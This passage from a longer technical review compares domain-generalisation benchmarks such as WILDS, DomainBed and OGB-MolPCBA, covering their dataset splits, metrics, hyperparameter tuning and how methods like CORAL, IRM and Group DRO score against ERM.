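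Two datasets have further conditions. For Camelyon17, submissions to the general-purpose track must train from scratch and may not use colour augmentation, because hospitals stain their slides differently and varying the colours can remove much of that difference. A second track allows both pretraining and colour augmentation. For iWildCam, Koh and colleagues accept entries that use MegaDetector, an animal detector trained on a large outside collection of photographs, but they mark these entries as different because the collection is not public and nobody else could run a controlled comparison with it.

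MillionTrees' *Submissions* page spells out a similar division in detail. MillionTrees is a later benchmark for finding trees in aerial images, and its organisers modelled the leaderboard format on that of WILDS. They divide entries into standard and non-standard submissions. Both kinds must report at least three random seeds, and neither may use the test set for training or for choosing a model. A standard submission must also meet these conditions:

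- It uses the official OOD validation set or, where there is one, the official ID validation set.
- It uses the validation set only to choose hyperparameters and does not add those data to the training set afterwards.
- It uses no additional data, labelled or unlabelled.
- It does not use batch statistics at test time.

The last condition concerns batch normalisation, which computes averages over each batch. If a batch of test photographs all came from one camera, the averages would reflect that camera's lighting and background, and the model would adapt to the test domain without anyone intending it.

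The MillionTrees list does not cover the choice of network, so an entry with a much larger network could apparently count as standard. Koh and colleagues' request to use the default network matters more for judging a method, because a larger network can add more accuracy than most methods do.

Neither document limits how many settings a contributor may try. A contributor could tune a method over 500 settings and compare the result with a baseline that Koh and colleagues tuned over nine. The Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), a collection of graph datasets on which Koh and colleagues modelled WILDS, at least requires contributors to report their tuning. According to its *Leaderboards* page, they must list every hyperparameter they tuned, the values they tried and the values they selected. OGB keeps a record of these lists but does not display them on the leaderboard.

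Koh and colleagues ask developers to save the test set for the final evaluation, but they rely on trust. In the code examples in WILDS's *Get started* guide, the package loads the test set with its labels, and one command computes the test score on the user's own machine, so researchers can check test scores as often as they like while developing a method. Koh and colleagues warn that the danger of overfitting is greatest where there are few test domains.

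WILDS 2.0 added unlabelled data to eight datasets for research on domain adaptation. It left the labelled data and metrics unchanged, so scores from before and after the update are comparable. The code has changed little since. In April 2025, ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the code's last update as January 2024.

### iWildCam

Each of iWildCam's 323 cameras is a domain, and Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to the three main sets at random. One of the dataset's 182 classes is "empty", for photographs without an animal.

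| Set | Cameras | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 | 129,809 |
| OOD validation | 32 others | 14,961 |
| OOD test | 48 others | 42,791 |
| ID validation | from the training cameras, on other days | 7,314 |
| ID test | from the training cameras, on other days | 8,154 |

A camera trap takes a burst of nearly identical photographs whenever something moves, so Koh and colleagues kept every burst within one set. Otherwise a model could score well on the ID sets by recognising an animal from a training photograph taken seconds earlier. They also removed test photographs of species that did not appear in the training set.

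The default model is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet that takes photographs resized to 448 by 448 pixels. Koh and colleagues trained it for 12 epochs with the Adam optimiser, in batches of 16. They tried nine settings, combining three learning rates with three strengths of weight decay, and the best was a learning rate of 0.00003 with no weight decay. If each setting ran for all 12 epochs, they chose among 108 checkpoints in steps 2 to 4 of the procedure, using photographs from 32 cameras.

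The metric is macro F1. For each species, the F1 score combines precision (the share of photographs labelled as that species that really show it) and recall (the share of photographs of the species that the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all species in the set. About 34% of the photographs are empty, so a model that labels everything "empty" would be about 34% accurate. Its F1 score would be 51% for that class and 0 for every other, so with all 182 classes present its macro F1 would be only 0.3%. Koh and colleagues chose this metric because rare species are often the ones ecologists most need to track. The Kaggle competition that supplied the data focused on average accuracy and used a different test set, so its scores are not comparable with those in WILDS.

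The drawback of macro F1 is that a few photographs can change it substantially. If a test set contains 100 species and one of them appears in a single photograph, classifying that photograph correctly can raise the species' F1 score from 0 to 1 and macro F1 by a full percentage point. The validation and test sets also contain different species, so their scores are on slightly different scales. For ERM, macro F1 was higher on the validation cameras than on the test cameras (37.4 against 31.0), while accuracy was lower (62.7% against 71.6%).

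The number of photographs per camera also varies widely, from 1 to 8,494 with a median of 194. A few busy cameras can therefore account for much of a 48-camera test set.

### OGB-MolPCBA

In OGB-MolPCBA, a model predicts how 437,929 small molecules behave in 128 laboratory tests, for instance whether a molecule binds to a particular enzyme. Each domain is a scaffold, a group of molecules with the same core structure. Chemists often want predictions for molecules unlike any they have tested, and a split by scaffold imitates that situation.

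The scaffolds are assigned by size, whereas the cameras in iWildCam are assigned at random. The largest 44,930 scaffolds form the training set, with an average of 7.8 molecules each. The next 31,361 form the validation set, with an average of 1.4 each, and the smallest 43,793 form the test set, with one molecule each. This gives the training algorithms the groups they can learn most from and makes the test set as varied as possible.

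The default model is a graph isomorphism network, which treats a molecule as a graph with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Every atom starts with a list of nine features, such as its atomic number and whether it belongs to a ring. In each layer, the network updates the vector $h_v$ that represents atom $v$ by adding up the vectors of its neighbours $N(v)$ and passing the sum through a small neural network (MLP). In its basic form, the update is

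$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \text{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant or a learned number. After one layer an atom's vector reflects its immediate neighbours, and after five layers it reflects atoms up to five bonds away. Koh and colleagues used five layers and vectors of 300 numbers. They also added a virtual node, an artificial extra node that connects to every atom, so that information can cross a large molecule quickly. Training lasted up to 100 epochs, with early stopping and a learning rate of 0.001.

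To compute average precision for one test, the evaluator ranks the molecules by their predicted chance of being active and averages the precision at the position of each truly active molecule. If the only two active molecules come first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The final score is the mean over the 128 tests, counting only molecules with a known result. Only 1.4% of the labels are positive, so a model that always predicted "inactive" would be about 98.6% accurate, whereas a random ranking would have an average precision of about 1.4%.

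Koh and colleagues took the data, split and metric directly from OGB. They also took the network and its main hyperparameters, because that network was then the best-performing model in OGB. The ERM baseline on this dataset therefore started from settings that other researchers had worked out for the same data.

OGB and WILDS still apply different rules to the same molecules. OGB requires ten random seeds where WILDS requires three, and it strongly advises contributors against tuning the seeds. It also asks for each model's validation score, its number of parameters and the hardware used. Contributors to OGB may use external data but must say so in the method's name, so its leaderboard lists pretrained models alongside models trained from scratch. WILDS would put them on separate leaderboards.

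### What the other methods inherited from ERM

In general, Koh and colleagues chose the learning rate, weight decay and batch size for ERM and used the same values for CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. They then tuned one further setting for two of the three methods:

| Method | Own setting | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | penalty weight | 0.1, 1, 10 |
| IRM | penalty weight | 1, 10, 100, 1,000 |
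| Group DRO | step size | 0.01 only |

WILDS used the OOD validation set for choosing penalty weights and for early stopping with each method, so the number of epochs could suit the method even though the learning rate might not. On iWildCam, it tried nine settings for ERM, three for CORAL, four for IRM and one for Group DRO.

Starting from ERM's settings is reasonable, since all three methods modify ERM and many practitioners would do the same when adding a new penalty to a working model. But it finds the best combination only if the best learning rate and weight decay stay the same when the method changes. On the celebrity photographs described earlier, Group DRO needed much stronger weight decay than usual to beat ERM. On iWildCam, ERM's best setting had no weight decay, so WILDS also trained Group DRO without it.

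Koh and colleagues partly deal with this problem through early stopping. A large network can train until its loss is close to zero in every domain, which leaves no worst domain for Group DRO to emphasise. Strong weight decay prevents this, and early stopping can too. Koh and colleagues did not report whether early stopping alone works as well as tuning both.

The inherited batch size may be a bigger handicap for CORAL. By default, CORAL and IRM use the same total batch size as ERM, with eight examples from each of a few domains. With batches of 16, as on iWildCam, CORAL aligns two of the 243 cameras at a time. A ResNet-50 represents each photograph with 2,048 features, and CORAL has to estimate their covariances from eight photographs per camera, so the estimates are very noisy. A larger batch would improve them, but Koh and colleagues did not try one in their search.

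CORAL and IRM differ from ERM in how they sample data as well as in their penalties. Their data loader samples domains with equal probability regardless of size, so a camera with 20 photographs is sampled as often as one with 8,000. The two methods would therefore differ from ERM even with a penalty weight of zero. This sampling can improve or worsen results. On CivilComments, Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM over ERM to the extra weight on small groups, not to the penalties.

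The grids for the penalty weights also don't seem to go low enough. On both Camelyon17 and OGB-MolPCBA, the smallest weight in the grid, 0.1 for CORAL and 1 for IRM, did best on the validation set. The usual next step would be to try smaller weights, which would bring both methods closer to ERM. CORAL and IRM therefore probably scored lower on these datasets than they would have with a wider search, though that search might only have shown that the best penalty weight is close to zero.

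On OGB-MolPCBA, the other methods did not inherit all of ERM's hyperparameters, because Koh and colleagues tuned the dropout rate (0 or 0.5) separately for each method. Combined with several penalty weights, this gave CORAL up to six settings and IRM up to eight, against two for ERM. Both still did much worse than ERM, apparently because they underfit the training data. ERM reached an average precision of 36.1% on its own training data even with dropout at 0.5, while CORAL reached 20.0% and IRM 15.9%, and Koh and colleagues found that these methods underfit even with dropout turned off. They suggest that the methods need more examples per group than the 7.8 molecules in the average scaffold. This failure is more convincing than those on iWildCam, although all the methods still shared ERM's learning rate and network size.

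A later benchmark for graph data, GOOD, tunes methods more evenly. GOOD's *Leaderboard* reports enlarging the search spaces, choosing all hyperparameters by average performance over three runs, and then running each final model ten times. On its dataset of molecules tested against HIV, for one type of scaffold shift, ERM scored 69.6, IRM 70.2, CORAL 70.7 and Group DRO 68.2, with standard deviations above 2. On OGB-MolPCBA, the same four methods ranged from 15.6 to 27.2. The dataset and the metric differ, so tuning may not explain the wider range, but the GOOD results show that IRM, CORAL and Group DRO do not always fall far behind ERM on new scaffolds.

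The WILDS baselines are good evidence that adding a standard penalty to a tuned ERM model rarely helps on these datasets. They are weaker evidence that CORAL, IRM and Group DRO would fail if each had its own hyperparameter search. If a new method beats the published CORAL score after a full search, part of the gain may come from the search, so the result does not show that the method is better than CORAL.

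### How WILDS measures ID performance

WILDS reports an ID score next to each OOD score to show how much performance drops when the domain changes. Koh and colleagues also ask contributors to report both scores for new methods. If a method raises both scores equally, it has probably improved the model in general rather than made it more robust to new domains.

To get an ID score, Koh and colleagues prefer to keep the test data the same and change the training data, and they describe five possible designs. The alternative is to test on data held back from the training domains, but the original test domains may be harder than those. For example, GlobalWheat trains on fields in Europe and tests on fields in Australia and North America, and wheat heads are harder to tell apart where the plants grow more densely. If the test fields are denser, a model would do worse on them even if it had trained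 on them.

| Design | Trains on | Scores on | Datasets with this as the main ID score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | test domains | test domains | none |
| Mixed-to-test | training and test domains together | test domains | RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW, PovertyMap |
| Train-to-train | training domains | new data from the training domains | iWildCam, Camelyon17, Py150 |
| Average | training domains | all groups on average, not the worst group | CivilComments, Amazon |
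| Random split | a random share of all data | another random share | OGB-MolPCBA |

Test-to-test isolates the effect of the shift best, but it needs as much labelled data from the test domains as the training set contains, and no WILDS dataset has that much. Mixed-to-test needs less because it moves only part of the test data into training. But the model then has to fit both kinds of domain at once, which may lower its score slightly.

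The choice of design greatly changes the gap measured on GlobalWheat. In the train-to-train design, ERM scored 77.1% on new images from European fields and 51.2% on the test fields, a gap of 25.9 points. For the mixed-to-test design, Koh and colleagues moved half of the test images into the training set, removed the same number of training images and scored the model on the other half. That model scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for a model trained only on Europe. The gap shrank to 13.7 points, so harder test images probably caused almost half of the original gap. On RxRx1, the mixed-to-test design widened the gap from 6.0 to 9.9 points, because the training experiments contained slightly more of a cell type that models find difficult.

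For iWildCam, Koh and colleagues considered the train-to-train design sufficient. They had divided a large number of cameras at random, so the training and test cameras should be about equally difficult. This allows a comparison of one model's scores on new days at the training cameras (47.0) and at the test cameras (31.0). However, the cameras vary so much that the 48 test cameras may not be a typical sample. Koh and colleagues note this variation and suggest that future work check the size of the gap with one of the stricter designs, though they expect the 16-point gap to remain.

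Neither of those approaches works for OGB-MolPCBA. Each test scaffold has exactly one molecule, so a model cannot be trained on one molecule from a test scaffold and tested on another. The training scaffolds are also small, and Koh and colleagues did not want to depart from the OGB version by holding out molecules from them. They instead used a random split, a common practice in chemistry, with the same proportions as the official split (80% training, 10% validation, 10% test). ERM's average precision was 34.4% on the random split and 27.2% on the official split.

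A random split changes the test molecules as well as the training molecules, so some of this 7.2-point gap could come from a difference in how hard the test molecules are. Koh and colleagues consider that unlikely to matter much because the share of positive labels is similar in all three official sets. They believe the true gap is larger, because the supposedly ID test set also includes molecules from new domains. At least 43,793 of the 437,929 molecules are the only ones with their scaffold, so about one in ten molecules in a random test set has a scaffold that does not appear in the training set.

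Koh and colleagues chose the hyperparameters that did best on the OOD validation set and used them for the ID scores too, in all ten datasets. Tuning for the ID scores would have raised them slightly, so the published gaps are a little too small. The gaps are not comparable between datasets because the designs differ. For example, the gap is 16.0 points on iWildCam and 13.7 on GlobalWheat, but this is not evidence that a change of camera does more harm than a change of continent.

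### How the design differs from DomainBed's

| | DomainBed | WILDS |
|---|---|---|
| Data splits | reshuffled in every repeat | fixed, except in PovertyMap |
| Test domains | each domain in turn | the same ones every time, except in PovertyMap |
| Tuning of ERM | 20 random settings per test domain | a fixed grid, such as 9 settings on iWildCam |
| Tuning of other methods | 20 random settings per test domain | mostly ERM's settings, plus a penalty weight |
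| Choice of model | three rules, each with its own results | score on the OOD validation set |
| What changes between final runs | splits, settings and initial weights | initial weights and order of batches |
| Reported spread | standard error | standard deviation |

Computing time probably explains much of the difference, though Koh and colleagues do not give it as their reason. According to WILDS's published timings, one run of ERM on a single V100, a 2017 graphics processor, takes between 2 hours (Camelyon17) and 15 hours (OGB-MolPCBA). One run on each of the ten datasets takes about 67 hours in total. A search of 20 settings with three repeats, even with a single fixed test set per dataset, would take about 4,000 hours for each method, or more than five months on one processor. The nine-setting grid for iWildCam takes about 63 hours.

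A grid also tests fewer values of each hyperparameter than a random search of the same size. The nine runs on iWildCam test only three learning rates, each paired with three weight decays, whereas nine random draws would test nine learning rates. If the learning rate matters much more than weight decay, six of the nine grid runs add little. However, a grid is easy to reproduce exactly, and another researcher can see at once which values Koh and colleagues did not try.

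WILDS keeps the chosen hyperparameters fixed across replicates, so its error bars, unlike DomainBed's, leave out variation from the hyperparameter search. If a penalty weight scored best on the validation cameras by chance, all three replicates would use it, and the spread between them would not reveal the problem.

Fixed splits remove a source of noise, since every method is tested on the same data. They also make the result depend on which domains the designers chose for testing. This hardly matters for OGB-MolPCBA, which has tens of thousands of test scaffolds, but Camelyon17 has only one test hospital. Koh and colleagues chose that hospital because its slides looked the most different from those of the other hospitals. ERM averaged 84.9% on the validation hospital and 70.3% on the test hospital, so a different choice could have made the shift look much milder. DomainBed would have tested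 on each of the five hospitals in turn and averaged the results, so the ranking of methods would not have depended on a single hospital.

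## What happened when methods were re-run under the same conditions

In DomainBed's main comparison, the thirteen alternatives to ERM scored between 3.3 points below and 0.9 points above it on average. On nine of the ten WILDS datasets, no alternative beat ERM by more than 1.8 points. Later studies found some larger gains, most of them from pretraining, augmentation or changes to the network. The rest came from methods that worked on one kind of data and failed on another.

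### DomainBed: fourteen methods on seven datasets

The table shows the accuracies that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained with training-domain validation, in per cent, averaged over test domains and three repeats.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Rotated MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 51.5 | 98.0 | 78.8 | 86.2 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 67.5 |
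| SagNet | 51.7 | 98.0 | 77.8 | 86.3 | 68.1 | 48.6 | 40.3 | 67.2 |
| Mixup | 52.1 | 98.0 | 77.4 | 84.6 | 68.1 | 47.9 | 39.2 | 66.7 |
| MLDG | 51.5 | 97.9 | 77.2 | 84.9 | 66.8 | 47.7 | 41.2 | 66.7 |
| **ERM** | 51.5 | 98.0 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 66.6 |
| MTL | 51.4 | 97.9 | 77.2 | 84.6 | 66.4 | 45.6 | 40.6 | 66.2 |
| DANN | 51.5 | 97.8 | 78.6 | 83.6 | 65.9 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 66.1 |
| ARM | 56.2 | 98.2 | 77.6 | 85.1 | 64.8 | 45.5 | 35.5 | 66.1 |
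| RSC | 51.7 | 97.6 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 65.5 | 46.6 | 38.9 | 66.1 |
| CDANN | 51.7 | 97.9 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 65.8 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 65.6 |
| VREx | 51.8 | 97.9 | 78.3 | 84.9 | 66.4 | 46.4 | 33.6 | 65.6 |
| IRM | 52.0 | 97.7 | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 65.4 |
| Group DRO | 52.1 | 98.0 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 66.0 | 43.2 | 33.3 | 64.8 |
| MMD | 51.5 | 97.9 | 77.5 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 42.2 | 23.4 | 63.3 |

MMD aligns features as CORAL does but measures distance differently, and CDANN is a version of DANN that aligns each class separately. VREx approximates IRM by penalising the variance of average loss across domains. MLDG uses meta-learning to train the network to generalise from some training domains to others. MTL and ARM give the network a summary of the domain as an extra input. SagNet randomises an image's style while keeping its content, and RSC hides the features that the network relies on most.

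CORAL has the largest lead over ERM, at 0.9 points, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point. None of the improvements was statistically significant. The size of the lead depends on which datasets are averaged. Nearly every method scores the same as ERM on the two MNIST datasets, which pulls the average differences towards zero. On the other five, CORAL averages 64.6% and ERM 63.3%, and on Office-Home alone CORAL leads by 2.2 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also state the one-point limit for all three selection rules, but in their own results CORAL leads by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation.

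Most of the large deficits come from DomainNet. IRM trails ERM by 1.2 points over all seven datasets but by only about a quarter of a point over the other six, where VREx is slightly ahead of ERM. MMD's DomainNet score has a mean of 23.4% and a standard error of 9.5 points, which suggests that one of the three repeats scored close to zero. MMD's last place therefore probably reflects a collapsed training run as well as how its models usually perform.

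The Colored MNIST results show little about IRM, the method the dataset was designed to illustrate. When the test domain had reversed colours, ERM scored 10.0% and IRM 10.2%, as expected with a selection rule that favours networks that rely on colour.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say the many near-ties arise partly because most of the methods can imitate ERM, for example when a hyperparameter search tunes a penalty weight towards zero. A tie can therefore mean that the method changed the network without helping, or that the search effectively turned the method off. The averages cannot show which happened, because they do not include the settings the search chose.

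Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that a broad claim such as "this method does not beat ERM" can't be proved, because it doesn't specify an exact experiment. Their finding holds for their networks, augmentation, search ranges and selection rules, and they leave readers to judge how relevant that setting is. They add that stronger implementations of some methods might still beat ERM. They recommend ERM as a safe choice, or CORAL, which had the highest average score.

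### RSC: how a gain of 2.3 points disappeared

In *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (2020), Huang, Wang and colleagues introduced Representation Self-Challenging (RSC), which repeatedly discards the most strongly activated features during training so that the network has to learn to classify from the rest. They reported that it significantly improves performance on new domains, with an average of 87.8% on PACS. This was the highest published result that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for that dataset, 2.3 points above DomainBed's ERM. The lead over ERM was largest on sketches (83.4% against 79.3%) and art (87.9% against 84.7%).

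When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC inside DomainBed, it scored 85.2%, or 0.3 points below ERM.

| Dataset | RSC as published | RSC in DomainBed | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 87.8 | 85.2 | 85.5 |
| VLCS | 75.4 | 77.1 | 77.5 |
| Office-Home | 63.1 | 65.5 | 66.5 |

The re-run lowered RSC's score on PACS but raised it on the other two datasets, so DomainBed's version of RSC was not simply worse everywhere. The published results on VLCS and Office-Home may come from a smaller network. Several differences could explain the drop on PACS, and no experiment has separated them:

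- **The search.** DomainBed drew two RSC settings, the shares of features and of examples to drop, uniformly between 0 and 0.5. Twenty draws may have missed a good combination with the learning rate and batch size.
- **The selection rule.** Training-domain validation may have passed over better RSC networks. Oracle selection raised RSC only to 86.2%, so a better choice among the same runs would probably not have closed the whole gap.
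- **The training recipe.** DomainBed's optimiser, augmentation and frozen batch normalisation may suit RSC less well than the original recipe.
- **The software.** On their code page, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that results fluctuate between computing environments. They recommend a larger batch size and early stopping, and they later changed RSC to introduce its difficulty gradually, as a curriculum.
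- **The data split.** DomainBed reshuffles the images in every repeat, while the original code reads them from prepared lists.
- **Chance.** The re-run has a standard error of 0.9 points.
- **Use of test data.** If test accuracy had influenced the original settings, the published score would be too high. Nobody has shown that this happened with RSC.

The RSC case shows why a published score is hard to compare with a baseline from another laboratory. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make the same kind of comparison when they claim that their ERM beats the best published results by 81.9% to 81.6% over four datasets. Those results come from papers that used different networks and, for Rotated MNIST, a different version of the data. The comparison does show that earlier papers had weak baselines, but only the re-runs compare the methods under the same conditions.

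### WILDS: three alternatives on ten datasets

Koh and colleagues compared ERM with CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. The first column of scores below is ERM's ID performance and the other four are OOD test scores. Each dataset uses its own metric, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | ERM, ID | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
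| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 63.3 | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

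At least one alternative beat ERM on only two datasets, CivilComments and iWildCam. On iWildCam, CORAL recovered 1.8 of the 16 points that ERM lost on new cameras, but IRM scored less than half as much as ERM. On OGB-MolPCBA, all three alternatives lost more than ERM did on new scaffolds. The differences on Camelyon17 are hard to interpret because each method's scores varied by 6 to 8 points across seeds. The three alternatives also mostly reused ERM's hyperparameters, so they may have scored lower partly because they were tuned less.

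CivilComments is the exception because it tests subpopulation shift and scores accuracy on the worst group. If a group supplies 1% of the training comments and the model gets half of them wrong, those errors add only half a percentage point to the average error, so ERM does little to correct them. Group DRO directly targets worst-group performance. When the test data come from a new hospital or camera, giving more weight to the worst training domain helps only if the new domain resembles it.

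Even on CivilComments, much of Group DRO's 14-point gain may be due to reweighting. In later experiments for WILDS 2.0, ERM scored 66.6% on the same test data when the training batches balanced toxic and non-toxic comments. That is 10.6 points more than the original ERM and 3.4 points less than Group DRO, though this split of the gain is approximate because the two ERM results come from separate experiments. Group DRO's 70.0% is also far below the 92.2% that ERM averaged over all comments.

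### What unlabelled data added

Koh and colleagues were optimistic about future methods partly because most of the ones they tested were developed for other problems. CORAL, for instance, was developed for domain adaptation, and WILDS 2.0 made it possible to give it unlabelled test inputs. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2022) introduced WILDS 2.0 in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets and tested seven methods that use them.

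This experiment was fairer than the first WILDS comparison. Each method had its own random search on each dataset, with settings chosen on the OOD validation set, and every method used the same augmentation for image classification. The study took more than 600 experiments and 7,000 hours of computing on V100 GPUs. The table shows the OOD test scores on three image datasets.

| Method | What it does with unlabelled images | iWildCam | FMoW | Camelyon17 |
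|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no augmentation | ignores them | 30.6 | 33.7 | 70.8 |
| ERM | ignores them | 32.2 | 34.8 | 82.0 |
| CORAL | aligns features with the labelled images | 27.9 | 34.1 | 77.9 |
| DANN | aligns features using an adversary | 31.9 | 34.6 | 68.4 |
| Pseudo-Label | labels them with its own current predictions | 30.3 | 33.7 | 67.7 |
| FixMatch | does the same, and trains on strongly altered copies | 31.0 | 32.1 | 71.0 |
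| Noisy Student | labels them with a fully trained teacher network | 32.1 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| SwAV | pretrains on them without labels | 29.0 | 36.3 | 91.4 |
| ERM with their true labels | trains on them as ordinary data | 44.0 | 58.7 | – |

The clear successes were Noisy Student and SwAV on Camelyon17 and FMoW. CORAL and DANN did worse than ERM on all three datasets, even though on Camelyon17 and FMoW they now had the unlabelled test-domain images they were designed to use. The implementations were probably not at fault, because every method tested except CORAL beat ERM on the standard DomainNet task of adapting from photographs to sketches.

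On Camelyon17, more than half of SwAV's apparent gain over ERM comes from data augmentation. SwAV scored 91.4% and ERM without augmentation scored 70.8%, a difference of 20.6 points. Adding the same augmentation to ERM accounts for 11.2 of those points, because the random colour changes imitate the hospitals' different stains. The other 9.4 points come from pretraining on unlabelled slides from the test hospital, which a domain-generalisation method could not use. SwAV's scores also varied much less between seeds than ERM's (2.0 points against 7.4).

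On iWildCam, the extra images came from 3,215 other cameras, none of them test cameras, which is closer to domain generalisation. No method beat ERM there, although ERM trained with the true labels of those images reached 44.0. The images were therefore useful, but the methods could not learn much from them without labels. On wheat detection, molecules and poverty mapping, every method did worse than ERM even with unlabelled data from the test domains. On the two text datasets, the differences were small. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues point out that the successful methods depend on augmentation, which is well developed for photographs but not for text or molecules.

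### A wider comparison with more gains

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, reached a more positive conclusion than DomainBed. They trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets, including Camelyon17 and iWildCam. The methods included IRM, CORAL, Mixup, DANN and SagNet, as well as larger networks, pretraining and several kinds of augmentation.

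For each dataset they chose a label and one other attribute, such as an object's shape and its colour, and built three training sets with different faults. In the first, colour and shape were correlated. In the second, some colours were rare. In the third, some colours were missing, which corresponds to domain generalisation. The test set contained every combination of shape and colour equally often. They tuned each method and ran it with five random seeds.

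Pretraining on ImageNet and standard image augmentation had the best typical ranks when colours were missing, and DANN also did consistently well. When colour and shape were correlated, the best method was CycleGAN, which learns to change an attribute of an image, such as an object's colour, and so fills in the missing combinations. DANN was generally the best of the domain-generalisation methods, but Wiles and colleagues found that these methods were rarely much better than ordinary augmentation. The best method also varied by dataset: augmentation or DANN performed best on images from a new hospital in Camelyon17, and a vision transformer or a simple fully connected network performed best on iWildCam.

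Wiles and colleagues present this as evidence of progress over ERM that DomainBed had missed. The two studies disagree less than that suggests, because their baselines differ. Wiles and colleagues count pretraining and augmentation as methods and compare them with a plain ResNet, while DomainBed gives both to every method, including ERM. Someone who trains a small network from scratch could gain a lot from the advice in either paper, but anyone already using a pretrained network with augmentation should expect much less from adding CORAL or IRM.

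Other design choices also affected the results. On one dataset of simple shapes, every method generalised perfectly to new shapes when the task was to name the colour, but not to new colours when it was to name the shape. Wiles and colleagues also found that random colour changes lowered accuracy on Camelyon17, whereas the augmentation in WILDS 2.0, which includes such changes, raised ERM's accuracy by 11.2 points. The studies used different networks and training sets, so each result could be right for its own setting.

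### Video, sound and machine vibration

For models that combine several kinds of input, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that specialised methods offer only "marginal improvements" over ERM. Its benchmark compares ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets, using 7,402 trained networks. Each method was tried at its default setting and ten randomly drawn ones. The setting that did best on validation data from the training domains was then re-run with two more seeds.

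The individual results vary more than this summary suggests. The table shows the highest average among the specialised methods in each comparison.

| Task and inputs | ERM | Best specialised method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in new kitchens (video, sound) | 59.8 | MBCD, 64.9 | 5.1 |
| Actions in new kitchens (video, sound, motion) | 63.0 | SimMMDG, 68.1 | 5.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (video, sound) | 68.9 | MOOSA, 71.0 | 2.0 |
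| Motor faults (vibration, sound) | 69.9 | MOOSA, 78.2 | 8.3 |
| Sentiment (video, sound, text) | 65.6 | MOOSA, 66.6 | 1.0 |
| Kitchens, with transformer networks (video, sound) | 56.0 | MBCD, 56.7 | 0.7 |
| Humans, animals and cartoons, with transformer networks (video, sound) | 74.7 | JAT, 76.2 | 1.5 |

Choosing the best of several methods after seeing the test scores exaggerates the gain, because one of them will usually do well by luck. On the humans, animals and cartoons, the 2.0-point gain is about equal to the standard deviation between seeds. The 8.3-point gain on motor faults is harder to attribute to luck, because MOOSA, which trains the network on extra tasks such as predicting one input from another, beat ERM under all four operating conditions. Another method, GMP, scored nearly as well (77.5%).

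However, the gains did not carry over from one task to another. MBCD, the best method on the kitchen task with video and sound, came last on motor faults with 69.1%, slightly below ERM. The gains did not carry over to other networks either. Replacing the convolutional networks with transformers cut the best gain on the kitchen task from 5.1 points to 0.7, though the transformer comparison included only four specialised methods. ERM also scored lower on the kitchen task with transformers, so a better baseline does not explain the smaller gain.

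A search of only ten draws may have hidden some gains, particularly for methods with narrow ranges of good settings. A method with several extra settings is more likely than ERM to miss its best combination in ten draws, as the earlier calculation for IRM shows. The paper's argument that the small search handicaps ERM and the specialised methods alike, and so could not have produced the finding of marginal gains, is therefore doubtful.

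Large pretrained models can do much better or much worse than other methods, depending on the dataset. The best version of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, correctly named 91.1% of the actions by humans, animals and cartoons without any training on the benchmark's data. The best specialised method with video and sound scored 71.0%. On the kitchens, the best pretrained model in the study scored 39.7%, 20 points below ERM. The 91.1% is useful, but it isn't evidence of domain generalisation in the usual sense, because CLIP had probably seen many animals and cartoons in training.

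### Activity recognition on smartphones

In the largest of these studies by number of runs, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (September 2026), Napoli and Borin trained 410,400 models to recognise activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. In one set of tests the new domain was another dataset, and in the other it was another position on the body, such as the shin instead of the waist.

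One study varied the training objective, the initial weights and the architecture separately. The objective was ERM or one of twelve alternatives, including CORAL, Group DRO, VREx and RSC. The initial weights were random or came from one of four kinds of self-supervised pretraining. The architecture was unchanged or had one of three modules added. The study tested every combination on four networks and chose settings and checkpoints by accuracy on the training domains.

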